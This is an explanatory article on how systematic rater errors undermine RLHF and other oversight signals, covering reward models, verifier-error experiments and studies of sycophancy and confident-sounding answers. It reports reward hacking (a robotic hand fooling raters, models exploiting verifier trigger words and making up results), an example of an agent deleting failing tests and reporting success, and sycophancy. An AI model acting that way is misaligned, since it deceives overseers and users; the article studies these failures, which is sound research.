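# How reliable human feedback is for overseeing AI when raters make systematic errors

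## How human ratings are used to train and test AI systems

Human feedback means people's judgments of an AI system's outputs, such as which of two answers is better, whether a summary is accurate, or whether a reply is safe. Developers use these judgments to train AI systems and to test whether they behave well. A rater is a person who scores or compares the outputs, and the rating target is what the rating should measure, such as correctness or real helpfulness. An oversight signal is any judgment of a system's behaviour that developers use to train, select or correct the system. Human ratings are the best-known example.

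Some rating mistakes average out over many raters, but systematic errors recur in the same kind of case no matter how many people rate it. How much these errors harm oversight depends on how the ratings are used.

Human ratings are mainly used to train AI systems through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, the system produces an output, the output is scored, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In a board game, the score comes from the rules. Nobody can write a rule that scores advice or essays, so RLHF bases the score on people's choices. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credit a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues with popularising the present form of the method. In that paper, raters compared clips of agents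 playing Atari games. In 2022, OpenAI used RLHF to train InstructGPT, a language model that follows instructions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats the three stages of InstructGPT's training as the canonical recipe.

### From comparisons to a reward model

Developers start with a language model that has learned little besides how to continue text from the web. They first train it on written answers to questions (about 10,000 examples for InstructGPT) until it replies to a question instead of continuing the text.

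Raters then see a prompt and two answers to it, and choose the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, a survey for statisticians, explain that developers ask for comparisons because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. Their running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. When asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, since political positions change. The rater preferred the second answer.

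Developers often collect finer judgments than a simple choice between two answers. Lambert describes five-step scales, which run from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, and eight-step scales, which rule out ties. For training, developers commonly reduce these ratings to a simple choice of A or B. Lambert also notes that both answers may be wrong, since the rating only marks one as better than the other.

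The second stage fits a reward model, a model that predicts human ratings and supplies the score for further training. The usual form comes from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, and the reward $r(x,y)$ is a single number that the reward model assigns to answer $y$ given prompt $x$. The left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the first answer has a reward of 3 and the second a reward of 2, the gap is 1, and the predicted probability that a rater prefers the first answer is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50%,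 and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

Rewards of −10 and −11 would give the same 73%. Liu and colleagues point out that comparisons determine only the differences between rewards. A high reward marks an answer as better than the alternatives but doesn't guarantee that it is good.

The reward model $r$ is usually a language model whose final layer returns one number instead of the next word. It is fitted one comparison at a time. If $y_c$ is the answer that the rater chose for prompt $x$ and $y_r$ is the one that the rater rejected, training lowers the loss $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r))$. When the chosen answer scores 1 point higher, the loss is 0.31. When the rejected answer scores 1 point higher, the loss is 1.31 and the correction is larger. If 73 of 100 raters choose the same answer, the average loss is smallest at a gap of about 1, so the fit reproduces the raters' split whether or not the 73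 were right. For InstructGPT, developers trained the reward model on comparisons for 33,000 prompts.

### Training against the reward model

In the last stage the AI system answers a new batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (commonly proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) shifts the system towards answers with high scores. No rater needs to read these answers. Technical writing calls the system a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible answer a probability, and the training objective is:

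$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy being trained, and $\pi(\cdot\mid x)$ is the set of probabilities it gives to all possible answers to the prompt $x$. $D$ is the collection of training prompts, $r$ is the fitted reward model, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts drawn from $D$ and answers drawn from the policy. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before reinforcement learning. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the average of $\log\,[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)]$ over the policy's own answers $y$. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the policy gives more probability to answers that the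 reference policy would rarely give. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

This objective has an exact solution, in which the policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as tilting the reference policy towards high-reward answers. If the reference policy gives two answers equally often and their rewards differ by 1, then at $\beta=1$ the trained policy favours the higher-scoring answer 73 to 27, the same split as among the raters. At $\beta=0.5$ the split is 88 to 12. At $\beta=0.1$ it is about 22,000 to 1, so a moderate majority among raters can become near certainty in the trained system.

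According to the same textbook, training without the penalty can collapse onto a narrow set of answers that exploit errors in the reward model. The penalty limits this by keeping the policy close to where it started, but it does not move the policy towards the rating target, which appears in neither term of the objective. Developers often repeat the whole cycle, and *Equilibrate RLHF* (2025) notes that each round uses its own starting model as the new reference policy. The penalty therefore limits movement within each round but not the total movement across rounds.

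Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, trains the policy on raters' comparisons without a separate reward model. The result still depends on the raters' choices.

### Rating errors and prediction errors

In RLHF, two kinds of error can make the score that developers train on differ from what they want, and discussions often conflate them. A rating error occurs when the rating differs from the rating target, as when a rater approves a wrong answer. A prediction error occurs when the reward model predicts the rating incorrectly, as when it gives a high score to an answer that raters would have rejected.

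Casper and colleagues list the problems of human feedback separately from the problems of the reward model. One of their cases is a clear rating error, which Krakovna and colleagues reported in 2020. Raters judged a robotic hand's grasping from flat renderings of a three-dimensional scene. The hand learned to move into the raters' line of sight to the object instead of towards the object, because the raters could not tell the difference on the screen. A reward model that predicted the raters' judgments perfectly would have trained the hand to do the same thing.

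Prediction errors and rating errors also require different tests. Developers measure prediction error by holding back some of the comparisons and counting how often the model agrees with the raters. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) did this for a model that writes scoring criteria for AI-written research reports. After the model was trained on a human preference reward, its criteria picked the report that people preferred in about 65% of held-out pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the shortfall may arise because raters disagree with one another. More comparisons or a better model might raise the figure, but even a perfect score would not show that the preferred reports were better. Finding rating errors requires a standard from outside the ratings, such as a known answer or an expert's verdict. The reliability of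 human feedback for oversight therefore depends mainly on rating errors.

On Arena, a public platform for testing AI systems, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, and their votes are used to rank the models. The ranking uses the votes directly, without a reward model, so there is no prediction error, but rating errors still affect the ranking. If similar people supply the training comparisons and the test votes, a system that gained approval in training because of a mistake they share will do well on the test for the same reason.

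### Three uses of the word "reference"

The reference policy is easy to confuse with the reference distribution and the expert reference. Suppose a company trains a medical chatbot and checks its raters against physicians, using short questions about common illnesses. The reference policy is the chatbot before reinforcement learning. The reference distribution is the range of cases on which the company measured how reliable the ratings are, here the short questions about common illnesses. The expert reference is the standard against which it checked the raters, here the physicians' verdicts.

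A model can stay close to the reference policy and still leave the reference distribution, because the KL penalty compares the two models' answers to the same prompt but does not limit which prompts users send. When a user pastes in a long and unusual case history, the chatbot may answer almost exactly as the reference policy would have, but the company still has not measured how well its raters judge answers of that kind.

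### Where human ratings enter now

Much of the scoring in AI training no longer involves a human rater. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes RLHF alongside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which developers use where answers have to be factually correct, as in mathematics and programming. In these fields, a program can compare an answer with a known solution. Many developers combine the two methods. According to Lambert, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, was trained at length on checkable problems before a later stage that combined such problems with reward models for general preferences.

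For tasks without a checkable answer, another language model can replace the human rater. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a single human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while a judgment from a leading AI model costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb, which is based on practice rather than measurement, is that human data are "high-noise and low-bias" and AI-generated preferences are "low-noise and high-bias". Human raters can also make systematic errors, however. His own chapter on preference data warns of raters who favour long answers, flattering answers and answers with the right opening words, so "low-bias" is best read as less biased than the AI judge. He also reports that leading companies still regard human preference data as a competitive advantage, and he expects teams that begin with AI feedback to add human data as they grow.

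Written rubrics are another substitute. A rubric breaks the quality of an answer into separate criteria, such as "includes exactly five artefacts", and a language model checks each one and combines the results into a reward. *JudgmentBench* (2026) calls rubrics and preference comparisons the two dominant forms of supervision in fields without verifiable rewards. The reward depends heavily on the quality of the model that does the checking, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) acknowledges, and people still influence the criteria. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), strong language models wrote the rubrics from reference answers, which stood in for expert supervision. These rubrics matched human preferences more accurately than rubrics written without reference answers. For the research-report criteria, too, human preferences remained the primary training signal, supplemented by an AI judge's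 quality score.

Human ratings can also guide the production of a much larger number of AI ratings. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a process in which people labelled a small "gold" set of comparisons under a strict protocol, and language models guided by those human preferences then produced further "silver" labels. In a second stage, reward models selected data at scale without further human supervision. This saves a great deal of labour, but a mistake that the human annotators share can spread to labels that no person has looked at.

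Lambert finds a similar division of labour in testing, where AI judges do much of the scoring because they are cheap, but people still have to create the benchmarks and the correct answers behind them. The safety report criticises how little outsiders know about how the most advanced models are developed, and Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest ones is unknown. By his count, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both its complete human preference data and an account of how its makers collected them.

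## Systematic error, random error and disagreement

Suppose that raters score answers from 0 to 10, and that one persuasive but faulty answer deserves a 4. The score that rater $i$ gives to item $x$ has three parts:

$$s_i(x)=t(x)+b(x)+e_i(x)$$

Here $t(x)$ is the rating target, $b(x)$ is the average gap between score and target across the whole pool of raters, and $e_i(x)$ is the remainder for rater $i$ on this occasion, which averages to zero. If the raters judge independently and the remainder has variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared gap between the mean of $n$ ratings and the target is $b(x)^2+\sigma^2/n$.

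Random error, $e_i(x)$, varies unpredictably, and its effect on the mean rating shrinks as independent ratings accumulate. Systematic error, $b(x)$, is a gap that recurs in a describable kind of case, such as answers that cite many sources. Suppose a faulty answer of this kind deserves a 4, the pool overrates such answers by 3 points on average, and $\sigma$ is 2. A single rater will typically score it between 5 and 9. The mean of a hundred raters will be very close to 7, which is more precise but still about 3 points too high.

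A misprint in one question can mislead everyone who rates it, but a model has little to learn from an error that no other item shares. An error tied to length, language or topic can recur across thousands of items, which gives a model a pattern to learn. Whether an error is systematic also depends on the pool of raters. One rater who always marks down jokes is predictable, but in a large and varied pool that habit works like random error because other raters have other habits.

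### Disagreement about values and missing information

Two raters can disagree without either making a mistake. When someone asks whether to move a parent into a care home, one rater may prefer the reply that stresses family duty, and the other the reply that stresses the asker's own health. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021) point out that theorems about the accuracy of majorities apply only where a decision can be factually correct or incorrect. Whether values and preferences can be correct is controversial. Developers can still choose a target, such as what most users would prefer, but a minority rating is then an error only relative to that choice.

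The reward model cannot distinguish these cases. A 73–27 split gives a reward gap of about 1 whether the 27 raters made careless mistakes or hold different values. Asking the same raters again gives some evidence of which it is, because careless mistakes tend to vary between sessions, while disagreements about values tend to persist. A systematic error shared by the whole pool also persists, and it looks the same in the data as a correct consensus.

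Missing information can mislead even a careful rater. If an AI agent deletes the software tests that failed and then reports that all tests passed, a rater who sees only the report has good reason to approve it. The raters who saw the robotic hand only in flat images were in a similar position. These errors count as systematic because they recur, however careful the rater, whenever the display leaves out the decisive fact. The theory of partial observability provides a formal treatment of this problem.

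Dietrich and List (2004) proved in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that, as the jury grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the probability that the shared evidence is not misleading. If the evidence misleads in 5% of cases, even a very large jury of ideal jurors will be right only 95% of the time.

### Majority votes and agreement

The optimistic case for adding raters goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet. He proved in 1785 that a majority vote becomes more reliable as voters are added, and approaches certainty, if each voter is right more than half the time and the voters' errors are independent. Raters' errors may not be independent even if the raters never speak to one another, because they share evidence, concepts and working conditions that can lead them to make the same mistakes.

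Suppose that on 90% of items each rater is right with probability 0.8, and on the other 10%, the misleading items, with probability 0.2. Within each group the raters err independently. A single rater is right on $0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.2=74\%$ of items. If each rater is right with probability $p$, a majority of nine is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=5}^{9}\binom{9}{k}p^k(1-p)^{9-k}$$

which is 98.0% for $p=0.8$ and 2.0% for $p=0.2$.

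| Number of raters | Ordinary items right | Misleading items right | All items right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 74% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 10.4% | 81.7% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 2.0% | 88.4% |
| 25 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 90.0% |

Taking the majority verdict of nine raters raises overall accuracy by 14 points, but that verdict is almost never correct on the misleading items. Beyond 25 raters, overall accuracy barely changes, because the majority is right on almost all ordinary items and wrong on almost all misleading ones. If the same 26% error rate were spread evenly over all items, nine raters would reach 94% accuracy, and a larger panel would approach 100%.

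Condorcet's theorem does not apply here because raters' errors are correlated across the full set of items. If one rater gets an item wrong, the item is more likely to be misleading, and the chance that the next rater is right falls from 74% to about 62%. Treating misleading items separately from the rest restores independence, but raters are right less than half the time on the misleading ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence, and concludes that larger groups may well be more reliable but not infallible.

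Agreement among the raters does not help identify the misleading items. Two raters agree with probability $0.8^2+0.2^2=68\%$ on both ordinary and misleading items, so discarding the items on which the panel splits would remove the same share of each. A unanimous panel of nine is still wrong one time in ten. Someone who knew only the 74% average and assumed independent errors would estimate that risk at about one in 12,000.

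Real data will be less symmetrical. Raters are close to guessing on some difficult items, and low agreement can then be a useful warning. High agreement can occur either because the answer is obvious or because the item misleads all the raters in the same way.

### What image classifiers tolerate

Some well-known evidence seems to suggest that rating errors do little harm. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained image classifiers on data with mostly wrong labels. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they added 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. About 11 in every 101 labels were then correct, compared with 10.1 if all the labels had been random, yet the best network still recognised 91% of the test digits. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, accuracy stayed above 85% with 10 random labels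 for every correct one.

Random labels push the network in different directions and largely cancel out within a batch of examples, while the slight surplus of correct labels pushes it in a consistent direction. Noise therefore weakens the learning signal without changing its direction, so more data can make up for it. On MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 clean labels to reach 90% accuracy when there were 10 noisy labels per clean one, and about 10,000 when there were 50.

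Rolnick and colleagues also biased the wrong labels towards particular classes, such as the digits that a network most often confuses. The networks still performed well as long as the correct label remained at least slightly more common than any other. In all these experiments, the wrong label could depend on the true class but "not on the image itself", so every picture of a 4 was equally likely to be labelled 9, whether or not it looked like a 9.

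Human errors do not follow that rule. If most people label deer in a certain pose as horses, "horse" is the most common label for those pictures, even though "deer" is the most common label for deer overall. Because the wrong labels are all wrong in the same way, more data of the same kind strengthens the error.

Studies of CIFAR-10N, a set of human labels for the CIFAR-10 photographs, found this sort of clustering. *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) examined a version in which about 17–18% of the labels were wrong. When people mislabelled a picture, they tended to choose the class whose pictures looked most similar. The deer in one tight group of mislabelled pictures were often labelled "horse", and the model learned erroneous features from such groups. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) found human errors harder to learn from than artificial errors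 at the same rate, because people tend to err on misleading or ambiguous pictures.

*Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* (2020) also found that networks handled uniform noise easily, but that noise tied to features of the input did more harm than noise tied only to the class. According to the survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a statistical test on Clothing1M, a large real-world dataset, rejected the assumption that its label errors were independent of the input. Rolnick and colleagues did demonstrate robustness, but to a kind of error that human raters cannot be assumed to make.

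### Systematic errors in reinforcement learning

Classifiers learn from a fixed set of labels, but in reinforcement learning the system produces the outputs that the scorer judges, so it can learn to produce more of whatever the scorer wrongly accepts. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this at ETH Zurich with a scorer whose errors they controlled.

The researchers chose sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answers a program (the verifier) can check exactly. The verifier gave a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, until the researchers built errors into it. A false positive rewards a wrong answer, and a false negative rejects a right one. Some errors were random flips, while others followed a rule, such as accepting any output that contained the word "Certainly". Throughout training, the researchers compared the faulty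 rewards with the true ones.

They trained two language models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with 256 outputs per step. The figures below are the percentages of correct attempts on 500 new problems. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B scored 20.6% and OLMo3-7B scored 16.2% at the same sampling setting.

| Error built into the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Course of training |
|---|---:|---:|---|
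| None | 85.6 | 93.5 | Normal |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 | Delayed |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 | Delayed |
| Rejects right answers in a common formula format | 85.2 | 93.0 | Delayed |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 | Stalled |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 | Stalled |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 | Collapsed |

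Random errors mostly slowed learning, although OLMo lost 13.5 points when the verifier rejected half of its right answers, which is more than a delay. Systematic false negatives often did little harm too, because the models could learn to avoid the rejected format. In an extreme version, the verifier rejected every answer in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, OLMo inserted repetitive words that got past the language detector, and both then improved at arithmetic.

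Systematic false positives did far more damage. When the verifier accepted near misses, almost every output earned the reward by about step 50. The training method compares several answers to the same problem, so the model stops learning once they all score 1. The two trigger words had different effects because they led to different behaviour. A model that opened with "Certainly" still did the sum, mostly correctly, while a model rewarded for "python" wrote code it could not run and made up the result.

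Egashira and colleagues measured this difference with what they call the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$:

$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y\in S_t}A^*(y)$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of outputs that contain the trigger, and $A^*(y)$ is how much better or worse output $y$ is than the other answers to the same problem, according to the true verifier. A positive value means that outputs with the trigger tend to be better than average. The researchers then did separate training runs, each using one of about 60 three-word phrases as the trigger. Frequent phrases with a negative value tended to cause collapse. With "reason step by", the model ended up repeating its instructions and solved about 2% of problems. Frequent phrases with a positive value led to a plateau, while rare phrases with a negative value tended to disappear and do no harm.

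The verifier's error rate at the start of training predicted the outcome poorly. When the researchers halved the range of accepted near misses by keeping only those on one side of the true value, the verifier made fewer errors at first, but training turned out worse. A different Qwen model never wrote "python", so the trigger based on that word did not affect it.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty verifiers and came to a similar view: the structure of an error matters more than its rate. For random errors they use a simple measure. If the verifier accepts a share $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $\rho^-$ of right ones, the average reward for a right answer exceeds that for a wrong one by

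$$J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

In theory, learning is slower when $J$ is between 0 and 1, does not occur when $J$ is 0, and collapses when $J$ is negative. Suppose that the raters in the majority example judge whether answers are right, and are as likely to accept a wrong answer as to reject a right one. For a single rater, $J$ averages 0.48 over all items, but it is 0.6 on the ordinary items and −0.6 on the misleading ones. With nine raters, the average rises to 0.77, but $J$ on the misleading items falls to −0.96, so the reward for those items favours wrong answers more strongly.

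Some systematic errors do little harm. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which incomplete software tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points but left accuracy on new problems unchanged. Random error can also be harmful, and one model in their review collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Gupta and Joshi mostly leave out reward models trained on human preferences, but they cite work on preference-based reinforcement learning in which errors tied to features of the input significantly degraded a method designed to withstand noise.

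These experiments suggest that the same mechanism can operate with human raters if they reliably approve a kind of wrong answer that the system can produce, because the training algorithm receives only a reward. The experiments cannot show how often people make such errors, or whether those errors would cause a plateau or a collapse. Egashira and colleagues specified the error patterns by hand, and in their main experiments the program followed each rule without exception, whereas a person might become suspicious after seeing many answers that open with "Certainly". RLHF also usually adds a reward model's prediction errors to the raters' own.

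Errors may be harder to exploit when they are inconsistent. In a further test, the researchers applied the "python" rule only some of the time. When it applied 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the models did not exploit the rule. On the misleading items in the majority example, each rater errs 80% of the time, while a majority vote of nine raters errs 98% of the time. If human errors behave like the program's, a majority vote could make an error easier to exploit by making it more consistent. None of these studies tested this with people.

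### Training that settles on a wrong answer

Developers watch the training loss, which measures how far a model's outputs are from the supplied answers, and they usually see a falling loss as a good sign. In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to the loss when the supplied answers or the training images are misleading.

In their main image experiments, they trained a classifier on clean CIFAR-10 data for 30 passes, then for another 10 to 50 with some of the automobile pictures mislabelled. When they changed half of the automobile labels at random, accuracy on clean automobile pictures ended at about 92–94%. In another condition, they again changed labels with a probability of one half, but chose the new label from the model's own predictions. If the model classified a picture correctly, they gave it the wrong class that the model rated most likely. If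 the model was wrong, they used its mistaken prediction as the label. Average accuracy then ended between 23% and 50%, depending on the length of training, and varied widely between runs. The loss rose briefly when the faulty labels were introduced and then declined.

In a third condition, the researchers kept every label correct but added a small, faint patch to the corner of the automobile pictures during training only. After 20 or more further passes, accuracy on automobiles without the patch was about 58–62%, roughly 30 points lower than before, while the loss kept falling. The patch is a misleading cue rather than a labelling error, so the result applies to human ratings only by analogy. The analogy is that a model can fit correct judgments for the wrong reason when an irrelevant feature accompanies them.

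Zhang and colleagues' language-model experiment comes closer to a systematic rating error. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on school mathematics problems and multiplied the answer by 1.25 whenever the question mentioned percentages, ratios or similar terms. Over 8,000 steps, the loss fell from 0.237 to 0.007. Accuracy on the problems with altered answers dropped from 67% to about 6%, while accuracy on the others fell only from 77% to about 70%. A developer who saw only the loss would have thought training was going well, and an overall test score would not have shown how much more accuracy fell on one group of problems than on the other.

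A validation set with the same flaw as the training data does not reveal the flaw. In a small demonstration with 433 chest X-rays, researchers selected the training and validation images so that every image of an enlarged heart was taken from the front and every image of a normal chest from behind. The classifier scored 97.9% on the validation images and about 40% on test images that broke this pattern.

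More data helped mainly when it contradicted the error directly. After the patch experiment, the researchers continued training on pictures of ordinary automobiles and of other objects that carried the patch. The share of predictions that changed when they added the patch to a non-automobile picture fell from 34% to 10%. Training on the same pictures without the patch reduced that share by only about 9 points. In a separate simulation of scientific discovery, up to ten random observations corrected a false ranking in none of 19 runs, while five observations from the neglected region corrected it in all 19. In each case the researchers had planted or selected the error themselves and knew where to look, but developers who rely on human ratings usually don't know where the errors are.

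## Errors measured in human ratings and the effects of training on them

Researchers look for errors in real human ratings in two main ways. Some compare the ratings with a known answer or an expert's careful check. Others search thousands of comparisons for features that are more common in the preferred answers, such as length or flattery. The second method covers far more cases, but it can't prove that the raters were wrong. For example, raters may prefer long answers because they contain more useful information.

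### Confident wording

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, compared crowdworkers' judgments with their own more careful checks. They had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and used hidden instructions to change the tone. One instruction asked for cautious and uncertain answers, another asked for authoritative and persuasive ones, and two more varied the complexity of the language. One group of crowdworkers scored each answer's quality from 1 to 5, a second marked specific errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the answers sounded. The researchers collected 7,200 annotations of 1,500 answers in all. Because a change of tone might also change how many mistakes a model actually makes, they checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

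The crowdworkers missed factual errors and misreadings of the request, more often when the answer sounded assertive and less often when it sounded hesitant. The bias is clearest in the hesitant answers. Crowdworkers reported more factual errors in these than in answers with the ordinary tone, but the researchers found fewer, apparently because hesitant answers were shorter and made fewer claims. Complex language did not bias the crowdworkers' estimates in this way.

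This bias is a systematic error. The main weakness of the evidence is the standard of comparison, because the people who checked the answers had also designed the study and acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased.

Raters may also give little weight to factual errors in their overall scores. In a separate part of the study, Hosking and colleagues used 900 answers to estimate how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer lowered it most. Factual errors and misreadings lowered it much less, although they matter more to anyone who relies on the answer. Crowdworkers also had trouble judging each criterion separately. When the researchers showed them an answer to a different question, they rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual and more self-contradictory. An irrelevant answer can still be accurate and consistent. Hosking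 and colleagues suspect that raters form a quick overall impression and let it influence how they judge the details.

Assertiveness and overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68. Part of this correlation may not reflect rater error, since good answers may also sound more confident. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same quality score. This is consistent with training on ratings increasing assertiveness, but the few models compared differ in many other ways, and Hosking and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

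### Length

Lambert warns about rater habits such as a preference for long answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, cite two 2023 studies that suggest this preference can lead to worse answers. Kabir and colleagues compared ChatGPT's answers to software questions with those on Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers. Wen and colleagues cite this study as evidence that people approve flawed answers when they are verbose. Singhal and colleagues fitted a reward model to upvotes from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and a language model trained to score well on it wrote long answers of lower quality.

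The Stack Exchange result shows that longer answers do not win only because they are better, at least among the answers the trained model produced. It does not separate the voters' preference for length from the reward model's own mistakes.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency of an AI system to seek approval by agreeing with people or flattering them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked whether human ratings encourage it. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons collected by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then estimated how much each feature contributed to winning:

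$$P(A \succ B)=\sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{23}\alpha_i\,\phi_i\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer $A$ has more of feature $i$, −1 if answer $B$ has more, and 0 if they have the same amount. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how strongly the feature predicts the raters' choice, and $\sigma$ is the same logistic function as in the reward model. The formula predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

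No single feature made more than about a 6-percentage-point difference to an answer's chance of winning. Agreement with the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chances. When two answers were otherwise alike, the more agreeable one therefore had a small advantage, but raters did not always choose flattery over truth.

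Sharma and colleagues also tested cases with a known answer. They collected 266 misconceptions and asked crowdworkers to choose between a reply that corrected the user and explained why, and one that argued persuasively for the misconception. Five people judged each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false. The raters hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves, so flattery can't explain their mistakes, although some may have shared the beliefs. The researchers selected each false reply as the most persuasive of 4,096 attempts, so ordinary answers would probably fool raters less often.

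A newer study by researchers at Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), weakens the broad claim that raters prefer agreement. It counts agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim calls for correction or qualification. The researchers used a language model to grade 41,783 cases from three datasets on whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. In two checks, the model's grades matched people's labels on 92% of 299 examples and 93% of 99 examples.

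The main measure is the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. In HH-RLHF these shares were 35.5% and 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points, and in the rest the two answers were equally agreeable. Chatbot Arena contains votes from the public platform now called Arena, and Community Alignment contains comparisons by annotators in five countries.

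| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Contested moral claims | Invalid moral claims |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +14.7 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +19.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | +3.3 | −2.3 |

When answers differed in agreeableness, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Much of that preference is harmless because it concerns claims that deserved agreement. However, the 23.4-point gap for invalid claims about morals and relationships in Chatbot Arena is worrying, and it has no counterpart in Community Alignment.

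Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute some of the difference to what each project asked people to do. Visitors to Chatbot Arena voted for the answer they liked, while the annotators for Community Alignment took part in a project about diverse values. The HH-RLHF raters had to judge answers as if they had written the requests themselves. An error measured in one pool of raters may therefore not occur in another. Training can also introduce errors when raters are right to favor agreement. If most claims in a dataset are valid, a reward model may learn to score agreement highly even when a claim is false.

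### Ratings after a conversation

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants who had a sycophantic AI system rated its answers about 9% higher in quality than participants who had a non-sycophantic one. They were also 13% more likely to say they would use the system again for similar questions. Both differences appeared in a study with hypothetical chats and in one with live conversations.

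In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini under different instructions. An "objective" version had to put accuracy first and hold its position unless the user offered a good reason to change it. A "hard-sycophantic" version had to agree even at the expense of accuracy. They also tested a milder sycophantic version and a baseline with no special instructions. When a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answers to factual questions, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6% and the hard-sycophantic version 8.7%.

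The researchers then assigned 200 people to discuss three policy questions with one of the versions, and another 198 to get feedback from one of them on emails they had written. People found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the baseline. The quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly between versions.

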